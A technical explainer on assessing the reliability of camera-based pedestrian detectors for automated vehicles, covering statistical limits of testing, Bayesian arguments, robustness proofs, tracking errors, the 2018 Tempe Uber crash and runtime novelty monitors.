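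*Pedestrian Detection* (2022) compares CityPersons with another collection, EuroCity Persons. The two are strikingly similar in camera position, image resolution and geography, yet detectors transferred poorly between them. A written description of the operating domain would cover both collections, so a test set can match the description and still not be representative.

Part of such a drop may come from differences in labelling rules, because a detector loses points for following the rules it learned. These experiments also tested only detectors from 2022 or earlier, and newer models trained on far more varied images may transfer better. The example car's manufacturer would have to measure the size of the drop for its own detector.

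Developers can test how a detector will perform in new cities by keeping whole cities out of the training data. Suppose the detector meets its target in each of ten such cities. The sample size for predicting its performance in the next city is then ten, however many pedestrians the cars met in each. If p is the share of all cities where the detector would miss its target, setting (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of p = 0.26, so it could still miss the target in about a quarter of cities.

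### Limits known since 1993

These difficulties predate learned detectors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

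Testing a program, repairing it and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where increasing testing nearly 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. Detectors should show a similar pattern because they encounter many different rare conditions.

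Three million encounters seems modest compared with these figures. At 20 encounters an hour, one miss in a million encounters is one miss in 50,000 hours, which is in the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. That miss rate may be low enough for the example car, which has a driver, but a driverless car needs a lower rate, closer to the range where testing becomes impractical.

Littlewood and Strigini describe what a clean record is worth in a more sobering way. Someone who starts with no knowledge about a system and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure should give it this probability of surviving a further time t:

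t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ the probability is one half, so after 3 million encounters without a miss, the chance of a miss in the next 3 million would be about 50 percent. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have that many encounters in less than four hours.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the failure-free formula to whole self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. If deaths do occur, estimating the fleet's rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths at the 2013 rate. The paper concludes that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone.

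### Adding what engineers already know

The probability that a detector is good enough, given that it passed, depends on how likely it was to be good before the test, so it can be far from the 95 percent in these calculations. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate detectors, of which ten never miss anyone and 990 miss people slightly more often than the claim allows. All ten good detectors pass, and so do about 50 of the bad ones, by luck. Only about one in six of the detectors that pass is good.

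Bayesian inference includes this prior probability in the calculation, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible miss rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the part of the distribution they made up. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90 percent confident that the miss rate is at most one in 100 million", and the method finds the least favourable prior distribution that fits the statement.

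Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the weaker bound that the assessor wants to claim. After n trials without failure, the lowest confidence in p that is consistent with the prior statement is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

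The formula treats a system that meets the goal as only just meeting it, and a system that misses the goal as only just worse than p, which makes such a system as hard as possible to expose. The table compares the miles Zhao and colleagues calculated for Kalra and Paddock's claim with the encounters the same formula gives for the example car. In both cases the goal is 100 times stricter than the claim.

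| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death, for parity with human drivers | Encounters without a miss, for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (classical formula) | 275 million | 3.0 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| 10 percent | 476 million | 5.2 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing to a quarter, but weak evidence makes it longer than the classical formula requires. No failure-free run, however long, can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about values below ε. The method also requires much more testing than the classical calculation once failures occur. Showing a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers after 43 deaths would take 79 billion miles of driving, compared with 5 billion in the classical calculation.

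The saving depends entirely on where the 90 percent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. They would estimate the figure from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. That argument can support confidence in a whole vehicle, but it doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector, because there is no complete specification to verify the detector against.

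A manufacturer's record with earlier detectors proves little about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of n previous projects, someone with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent therefore takes eight successes in a row. Here, a success would be a detector that misses at most one pedestrian in 100 million, and the manufacturer would first need a way to establish that each earlier detector had met that standard.

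Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable distribution for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below p, may be favourable for another, such as the expected number of failures. Using the same distribution for both could therefore cause overconfidence, so an assessor has to search for the least favourable distribution separately for each quantity of interest.

### Proofs about the surroundings of one image

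Tests check separate points in the input space, and defects can lie between them, as ONR notes. Formal robustness verification tries to close some of these gaps by proving that the model gives the same answer for every image in a small neighbourhood of a test image. The neighbourhood is usually all images in which no pixel value differs from that in the test image by more than a fixed amount r.

A toy model with two pixels shows how this works. The pixels have brightness a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. The model computes h = max(0, a − b) and then the score 2h − 0.4, and it reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. The score for this image is 0.6. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, so a − b lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the score between 0.2 and 1.0. This proves that the model reports a pedestrian for all of the infinitely many images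 in that range. If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the lowest score is −0.2 and the proof fails. In this case the failure reflects a real weakness, because the model gives the image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 a score of −0.2 and doesn't report a pedestrian.

In a larger network, the proof can fail even though the model is robust. Suppose two internal values are always equal and each can vary over a range 0.2 wide. Their difference is always zero, but a program that tracks only the range of each value will calculate a possible difference of up to 0.2 in either direction. Such errors grow from layer to layer. The program can avoid them by checking separately each combination of active units (those with input above zero) and inactive units. With 300 units that could be either, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Methods for large networks therefore give loose ranges, cover only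 very small neighbourhoods or take a long time to run.

For a frame from the example car, a neighbourhood of two brightness levels out of 255 contains about 10 to the power 4.3 million images, far more than any test could cover. Yet the next frame of the same video is almost certainly outside it, because the car has moved 46 cm, the edge of a dark coat has shifted across a pale wall, and some pixels have changed by 100 levels or more. A proof of this kind is useful against sensor noise and small deliberate disturbances, but it does not cover the same woman one step later. Like any invariant, it also does not show that the original answer was right.

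Zhao, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues have proposed a way to turn local results into an estimate of reliability. Engineers divide the input space into regions, estimate for each region i the share λᵢ of inputs on which the model is wrong, and weight it by the probability wᵢ that an input in operation falls in that region:

estimated failure probability = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + w₃λ₃ + …

Suppose, using three coarse regions, that 80 percent of encounters occur in daylight with one miss in 100,000, 19 percent on lit streets at night with one in 10,000, and 1 percent on unlit streets with one in 100. The total is 127 misses per million encounters, of which 100 occur on unlit streets. If unlit streets make up 3 percent of encounters and daylight 78 percent, the total rises to about 327. The accuracy of the estimate is therefore limited by the weights for rare and difficult regions, for which engineers have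 the least data.

The regions in a real application also have to be small enough that one answer is correct throughout each. Full camera frames have far too many such regions to test, so engineers have to sample them and assume that the ones they skip are similar. This again requires a representative sample. The weighted sum still makes better use of each test image than a plain count of right and wrong answers, because it takes into account whether slight noise would have caused the detector to miss.

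### Counting crashes instead

A company that already has cars on the road can compare their crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers, instead of testing the recognition component separately. This measures the harm people care about, and it doesn't require labelled frames or a definition of a pedestrian.

Early self-driving fleets drove too few miles to show whether they were safer than human drivers. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about one injury would be expected over that distance, which is too few for a meaningful comparison. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020. At the human rate, about 0.2 deaths would be expected over that distance,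 so even a record with no deaths would have shown little about the cars' rate of fatal crashes.

Larger fleets, such as Waymo's today, can support claims about injuries and serious crashes, but the result then depends on the human benchmark. Human drivers do not report every crash, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that including unreported crashes raises the human rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A fleet that records every scrape would look twice as bad as it should against the lower figure, and a company that left out its own minor crashes but used the higher figure would look too good. The benchmark should also come from similar roads and times of day, because a fleet that avoids snow and motorways has an easier task than the average driver.

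Even a sound comparison shows little about a camera component. If a robotaxi's camera misses a pedestrian whom its laser sensor detects, there is no crash, so the statistics do not change. In the example car, the driver likewise keeps most misses from causing crashes. A good record would therefore not apply to the same detector in a vehicle without the laser or the driver.

The record also comes from particular software in particular places. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it a company can carry over to a new city or software version. In their example, a fleet has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to show parity with human drivers. If the company is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for its cars, it needs no further testing there. If it is 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 percent, it needs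 about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required. The same figures apply to a new software version in the first city.

The last result looks paradoxical because the company seems worse off for having evidence. This happens because in the first city it could draw on 90 percent prior confidence in the engineering goal, whereas in the second it has only the 80 percent belief that things are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving the old evidence a partial weight, as a compromise between discarding it and counting it in full. With a weight of one quarter, for example, 2 million clean encounters in one city would count as 500,000 in the next. Somebody still has to justify the chosen weight, and similarity between places is hard to measure, as the transfer experiments with near-identical data sets showed.

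A new version can be worse in ways that do not appear in crash statistics. The software release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, had caused no collision that the company knew of.

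## Errors across a sequence of images

The harm from missed detections depends on how long the detector misses someone, and when. When a pedestrian comes into view 40 m ahead, the detector can miss her in any four of the 45 available frames without harm if it finds her in the others. If she steps out 19 m ahead, missing her in the first four frames means an impact at about 20 km/h. Both cases count as four misses when accuracy is measured per frame. Developers usually report accuracy this way because a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour, whereas counting misses per encounter takes millions of encounters.

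### How a tracker links detections

The detector processes each image separately, and software called a tracker links successive detections of the same object. For each object it is already following, the tracker uses the last known position and speed to predict where the box should be in the new frame. It then pairs the predicted boxes with the detected boxes that overlap them most, a step called association. This is easy with one person, because the box moves so little between frames. In SMIRK's images, someone 20 m away who walks across the road at 1.5 m/s moves only about two pixels from one frame to the next. When two people pass each other in the image, however, the tracker can mix them up and assign each the other's direction.

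A detection that matches no existing track may be a new person or a false detection. The tracker starts a provisional track and confirms it only after repeated detections, for example in four of six consecutive frames. If the detector reports something false in 1 percent of frames, at random, four such errors would fall within six frames less than once in 60 hours of driving, even if they all appeared in the same place. A life-size poster of a person could still be confirmed, because the detector may report it in every frame.

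If an object must be detected in four of six frames to be confirmed, confirmation comes 0.1 to 0.17 seconds after the first detection, and the car travels 1.4 to 2.3 m in that time. A stricter rule can delay confirmation much longer. If the detector has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, it has a 98 percent chance of detecting her in at least four of the first six frames, but only a 53 percent chance of detecting her in all six.

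When a confirmed track matches no detection, the tracker keeps it for a while and moves it at its last known speed, which bridges short gaps. The tracker deletes the track after a set number of consecutive misses. With a limit of five, deletion comes after 0.17 seconds, and if the detector then finds the pedestrian again, confirmation takes at least another 0.1 seconds. A limit of 30 would avoid this, but the car might then react for a second to someone who has left the road. If she has merely stopped walking, the predicted position will be off by 1.5 m after that second.

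Deletion also discards the history from which the tracker calculates speed. At 20 m, a one-pixel error in the box is half of a walker's movement between two frames, but only a twentieth of her movement over ten frames. The tracker therefore needs about a third of a second of detections to estimate reliably how fast she is crossing.

### Misses that come in runs

How well these rules work depends on whether the detector's misses are independent. If it misses 10 percent of frames independently, the probability that it misses five given frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

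Now suppose that 1 percent of pedestrians are hard to detect, perhaps because they wear dark coats in front of dark hedges, and that the detector misses them in 95 percent of frames. For the overall rate to stay at 10 percent, it must miss everyone else in 9.1 percent of frames. The probability of five misses in a row is then

0.01 × 0.95⁵ + 0.99 × 0.091⁵ ≈ 0.0077

This is about 770 times as high as before, and almost all of it comes from the hard pedestrians.

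The difference grows over the 45 frames of an approach. With independent misses, the chance that the tracker never confirms the pedestrian under the four-of-six rule is less than one in a trillion. In the second case, the tracker leaves more than 99 percent of the hard pedestrians unconfirmed, so the car misses about one pedestrian in 100, even though both detectors have the same miss rate per frame. If engineers cut the miss rate for the easy pedestrians from 9.1 to 4 percent, the overall per-frame rate would fall by half, but the car would still miss about one pedestrian in 100.

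Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of such gaps in a simulator. They bypassed the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and gave the system the true positions of objects with chosen errors added. In one series of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the simulation made that vehicle disappear and reappear. They varied the share of time it was visible and the average length of the gaps. Collisions became rarer as the visible share rose to about 75 percent, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps mattered much more. When the gaps were short, the car could avoid a collision even if the other vehicle was visible only a small part of the time.

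In another test, a pedestrian walked across the car's path. The simulated perception detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to recognise them as the same person from one frame to the next. As the probability of losing track approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path and did not brake. A car can therefore hit someone even when its detector scores 100 percent per frame. Losing track often did less harm when the car was following a vehicle, because that vehicle was already in its lane and its direction hardly mattered. These errors were artificial, so the tests show which kinds of error are dangerous but not how often real detectors make them.

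To work out how reliable a detector must be in each frame, engineers have to start from the sequences of errors that lead to a crash. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define hazardous patterns, such as a run of misses within 20 m of the car. They then calculate the probability of each pattern from the error rate per frame, using a separate formula for each external condition. In their example, a car waiting to turn left repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but errors caused by the reflectance of the oncoming car's surface as dependent, because the same surface is there in every frame. Engineers would have to check that errors in rain are in fact independent, since a drop of water can stay on the lens for many frames.

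This method works only if engineers know which conditions to separate. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use a program to find them. It groups recorded situations by features such as weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast, and calculates the share of errors in each group. The resulting rules are readable, and the car can also use them while driving to recognise when its perception is unreliable. On recorded driving data, a monitor using these rules improved safety more than the alternatives they compared it with, while keeping the driving function available. Engineers also need to record how long each run of errors lasts, because two groups can have the same share of errors even if the detector occasionally misses everyone in one group and misses a few people almost all the time in the other.

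### Checks that time makes possible

A sequence of images also reveals errors that no single image could. Simon Burton of Bosch points out in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018) that a pedestrian in the centre of one image should not vanish, jump sideways or turn into a road sign in another taken milliseconds later. Software can check for such events without knowing the correct output. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used this idea to look for objects that detectors had missed. Detectors often failed to find an object in successive frames even when little had moved, so a tracker estimated where the missing object should be, and a second model predicted whether the detector had made an error.

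*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) tested position checks by shifting the reported locations of objects. In one test, the checks found more than 95 percent of brief shifts larger than 0.4 m. For the example car, a shift of that size between two frames would mean a speed of 12 m/s, about the peak speed of the fastest sprinters. The checks found fewer errors when shifts were more frequent and so lasted several frames. A permanently wrong position does not jump after the first frame.

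*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that generates consistency assertions, short programs that test whether a model's outputs agree over time. The developer specifies how to identify each object, which of its attributes (such as class) should stay constant, and a time T. The tool flags any object that changes in one of those attributes, or that appears, disappears and reappears within T.

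They tested the tool on a vehicle detector and a night-time video of a street, then inspected 50 random alarms of each kind to see whether they were justified. Real detector errors caused 48 of the alarms about flickering vehicles and 44 of those about vehicles that appeared only briefly. The rest came from mistakes in identifying which boxes belonged together. Some of the detector errors had higher confidence scores than 94 percent of all boxes, so checking only boxes with low scores would have missed them.

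Kang and colleagues also used the assertions to correct the detector's outputs automatically and retrained it on 1,000 frames, most of which had triggered the flicker alarm. Its mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall across thresholds, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 percent without new human labels. The detector had originally been trained on still images of everyday scenes, so one already trained on road video might gain less.

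The inspection measures how many alarms were justified, but not how many errors triggered no alarm. A pedestrian the detector never finds causes no inconsistency. Someone it finds in 5 percent of frames appears in two or three of the 45, and an automatic correction could delete those correct detections as false. A program can recognise a flicker only when the object reappears, and by then the car may have needed to brake. If the program instead raises an alarm as soon as someone vanishes, it will also raise one when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. The checks also need frequent images. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker check on a second data set because it had only two frames a second. At that rate, the example car would travel 7 m between frames.

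### Requirements written in temporal logic

Engineers can state such expectations more precisely in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what is true at different times. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a version for object detectors. Its formulas refer to the objects in each frame, their classes and scores, and the time the camera recorded it.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, give an example: the system must assign a class to every new object within one second, and the object must then keep that class until it disappears. In simplified notation, the second half is

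□ ∀x ∀c: Class(x) = c ⇒ □ (Present(x) ⇒ Class(x) = c)

Here "□" means "in this frame and every later one" and "∀" means "for every". In words, any object x that has class c in some frame must have class c in every later frame in which it is present.

A program can check this formula against a recording. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show the output of a detector called SqueezeDet on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving videos. The detector labels one road user a cyclist in the second frame and a pedestrian in the third, 0.04 seconds later, which violates the formula. If the formula is too strict, engineers can relax it, for example by requiring the right class in at least four of five frames.

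TQTL cannot describe how regions of an image relate to each other. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore combine it with a spatial logic to form Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). In STPL, engineers can require that an object's boxes in neighbouring frames overlap by at least 10 percent, which rules out sudden jumps. Checking public driving data with STPL revealed inconsistencies in the data's labels.

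Checking complicated formulas can take too long to be practical, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a part of the language that a program can check efficiently in recordings. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present PerceMon, a tool that checks TQTL formulas, including some about space, while the system is running. They used it on detectors and trackers in CARLA, a driving simulator.

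Like the invariants for single images, these formulas check whether outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct. In the KITTI example, the change from cyclist to pedestrian might not matter to a car that brakes for both. It becomes dangerous if the rest of the software treats the two differently, or discards earlier information about the object when the label changes.

### The Tempe crash

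On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with cameras, radar and lidar. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with a human operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs from the car's data what the software took the woman to be:

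| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
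| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were. If it classified the woman as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to accumulate new positions, it predicted that she would travel along her lane. Her successive positions led across the road, but the software never used enough of them together to predict that she would cross.

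The design also did not account for pedestrians who might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. The system could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it continually classified that person as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as one, and even if it had in some frames, the next change of class would have erased the history needed for the prediction.

The car was about 107 m away when its radar first detected her. Within Uber's limits on automatic braking, it could have stopped in about 42 m, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, it was still roughly 48 m away. The system continued to detect her until the crash, so a score that counted only whether it had found an object would have been high. The class formula might also have missed the problem, because the software treated the woman as a new object after each change,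 and a new object has no earlier class to keep. A rule against objects that vanish or appear in the middle of the road would have exposed the problem.

1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would take harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, the design still ruled out emergency braking, because braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash. The car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, but hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

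The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against operator complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause did not name classification or tracking.

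In its separate findings, the agency describes the perception failure as a known kind of limitation whose risk Uber had not adequately managed. It also criticises Uber for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

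The crash is weaker evidence about camera detectors than about tracking, because the classifications in the table came from radar and lidar, and the woman is visible in the forward camera recordings only for about the last two seconds. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably more than the recordings show.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Uber reported that in its own simulation, using sensor data from the crash, a September 2018 version recognised the woman as a pedestrian from about 88 m away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much difference keeping the earlier positions made.

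## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Consistency checks compare a detector's outputs with one another, so they cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector never reports. A runtime monitor can instead examine the input and raise an alarm when it is novel, meaning unlike the training data. Such a monitor needs no definition of a pedestrian or advance list of unusual sights, but it does need a measure of unfamiliarity. The detector's own confidence score is a poor measure.

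### How a detector can be confident and wrong

Training lowers the loss on the training images but does not limit the scores that the detector gives to other images. Suppose a very simple model measures how tall and narrow a shape is, on a scale where most pedestrians in the training images are near 1 and most other objects are near 0. It turns the measurement x into a confidence score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 0.5)))

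A typical pedestrian, with x = 1, gets a score of 0.88. A thin pole, with x = 3, is far outside the range of the training images but gets a score of 0.99995, because the score rises with distance from the boundary between the two classes, even where there were no training examples. Developers can calibrate the scores so that about 83 percent of boxes with a score of 0.83 are correct, but the calibration holds only for images like those used to calibrate them.

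An input can be unfamiliar because a known object appears in strange conditions, such as a woman walking through heavy snow. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025) tested six detectors on photographs altered by compression, changes in brightness, noise and blur. Severe alterations significantly reduced the performance of all six, though the detectors differed in which kinds of alteration affected them most.

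An unknown object may look enough like a known class that the detector draws a bounding box around it, as it did with the pyramids in SMIRK's tests. The detector assigns the wrong class, but the monitor can at least examine the box.

The detector may also mistake an unknown object for background and report nothing. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that training encourages this, because objects without labels count as background and the detector learns to ignore them. A monitor that scores only the detector's boxes can't flag an object that has no box. The man behind the mattress could be overlooked in the same way, although he belongs to a known class.

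### What the common scores measure

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, then uses softmax to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax confidence is the largest share. It measures how far one known class scores above the others, so it can be high for an object that fits none of them well.

The energy score uses the overall size of the raw numbers z₁, z₂, … as well:

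energy = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

Suppose the raw numbers for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 6, 2 and 1 for one object, and 1, −3 and −4 for another. The differences between the classes are the same, so softmax confidence is 0.98 for both. The energy is −6.0 for the first object and −1.0 for the second. Higher energy means weaker overall evidence for the known classes, so the monitor would treat the second object as less familiar. But energy depends on the same raw numbers as softmax confidence, and a novel object can also produce large ones.

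Other scores use features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it assigns a class. One method measures the distance from the new object's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the average for a class, relative to how much they normally vary. If a feature averages 5, a value of 7 is unusual when the standard deviation is 0.5 but ordinary when it is 2. Both methods can fail if the network never learned a feature that distinguishes the novel object from familiar ones.

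Some monitors, including SMIRK's novelty check, use a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each image and rebuild it. The reconstruction error is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. A large error suggests an unfamiliar input, provided the autoencoder rebuilds familiar patterns best. However, an unfamiliar object that is plain grey may still be easy to rebuild, while a familiar but crowded street may be hard. If the monitor checks whole frames, small objects also have little effect on the average error. With SMIRK's lens, an adult 40 m away fills only about 0.1 percent of the frame.

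An ensemble consists of several models trained separately for the same task. If five detectors give an object scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, their disagreement indicates that the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same images can fail on the same inputs. Ensembles also need more computing power. Running SMIRK's recognition step five times in sequence would take about 110 milliseconds, while the example car's camera delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

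None of these scores measures whether the detector is wrong, since it may correctly detect a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat and miss one in a scene that looks ordinary.

### How well monitors find unknown objects

Researchers often summarise a novelty score by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one. Another common measure is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set to classify 95 percent of the other group correctly. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that both figures can look good even when a detector overlooks most unknown objects.

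The usual benchmark for monitoring object detectors runs a detector trained on one collection of images on other collections that are supposed to contain none of the classes it was trained to recognize. Every box the detector reports therefore counts as an error that the monitor should flag. But some of the images contained people, a class the detectors had been trained to recognize, so a monitor lost points for accepting a correct detection. Images in which the detector reported nothing also had no effect on the score. For one detector trained on driving images, these made up 59 percent of one test collection.

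Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images and counted how many labelled unknown objects each method found. They adapted several families of scores to three detector designs. On average, the methods correctly identified about 14 percent of unknown objects that resembled known classes, such as a fox for a detector that knows dogs. When detectors trained on driving scenes were tested on very different images, scores based on the final outputs identified about 3 percent of unknown objects, and those based on features about 9 percent. Similar objects were easier to locate but more likely to be mistaken for a known class. A lower confidence threshold would give the monitors more boxes to examine, so these figures also depend on how developers set up the detector.

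Ilyas and colleagues tried to solve the problem during training by using an image generator to paint unusual objects, such as animals and household items, into street photographs. A second model corrected the boxes and removed failed attempts. They then trained a detector to report such objects as an additional class. The table compares this detector with VOS, an earlier method that trains the detector on artificial outliers in its features, and with an ordinary detector whose boxes all count as possible unknown objects. Each cell gives the share of unknown objects found and the number of false detections.

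| Test set | Ordinary detector | VOS | Added class for unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle (557 objects) | 25.5%, 144 false | 2.9%, 17 false | 85.2%, 471 false |
| RoadAnomaly (731 objects) | 60.9%, 6,772 false | 39.8%, 2,359 false | 57.3%, 1,222 false |
| LostAndFound (1,928 objects) | 28.7%, 3,932 false | 17.3%, 921 false | 64.6%, 2,565 false |

With the added class, the detector found far more of the small obstacles in RoadObstacle and LostAndFound. But even on RoadObstacle, where the results were best, about half of the detections in this class were false. Adding the class also slightly reduced performance on the car's main task, detecting known classes. In a related comparison, average precision fell from 42.3 to 41.4 percent for pedestrians and from 35.8 to 32.3 percent for bicycles.

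The test objects may again not have been novel, since 20 of the 90 kinds of object that Ilyas and colleagues painted into the training images also occur in the test sets. Removing those 20 kinds from training lowered average precision by at most 1.5 percentage points for one detector and by 3.6 points for another. Removing 20 kinds that did not occur in the test sets lowered the second detector's average precision even more, so the loss seems to come from reduced variety. The method apparently generalises to kinds of object it has not seen.

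The definition of "novel" also leaves out much of what matters for the example car. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the main road benchmarks as focusing on animals, unusual vehicles, and small obstacles such as boxes and debris. A good result on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a monitor would notice smoke, a dirty lens or a pedestrian with an unfamiliar outline.

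### False alarms when novel inputs are rare

Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of novel frames and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones. If one frame in 10,000 is novel, an hour of driving at 30 frames a second gives these averages:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel frames | 10.3 | 0.5 | 10.8 |
| Familiar frames | 5,399 | 102,590 | 107,989 |

Only about 0.2 percent of the alarms are correct, and the monitor raises 1.5 false alarms a second. The percentage is this low because novel frames are rare. If half of all frames were novel, 95 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, so the problem does not show up in a benchmark where a large share of the test images are novel.

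For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to cut false alarms by a factor of more than 500 while still catching 95 percent of novel frames. Even then, it would raise about ten false alarms an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on if the car responds to an alarm by slowing slightly or by making an emergency stop.

Adjusting the detection threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more novel frames through, and developers need examples of novel inputs to measure how many. They can set the false alarm rate using familiar images alone, but any claimed detection rate applies only to the kinds of novelty in the test.

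### Alarms over several frames

Responding only after five alarms in a row can fail to filter out false alarms because they, like misses, tend to come in runs. Suppose that false alarms and novel inputs both last for 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds. The car would then have 120 false episodes an hour and one novel encounter about every four hours. The five-frame rule would remove none of the false episodes, so still only about 0.2 percent of episodes with an alarm would involve a novel input.

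Counting alarms over a longer period works better for conditions that persist. In a normal minute, the monitor flags about 90 of 1,800 frames. If the car drives into smoke that makes every frame novel, the count rises to about 1,710. Even with clustered false alarms, a change that large would be easy to notice. A minute is too long to take to detect a pedestrian 40 m ahead, but the count could be used to detect that the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

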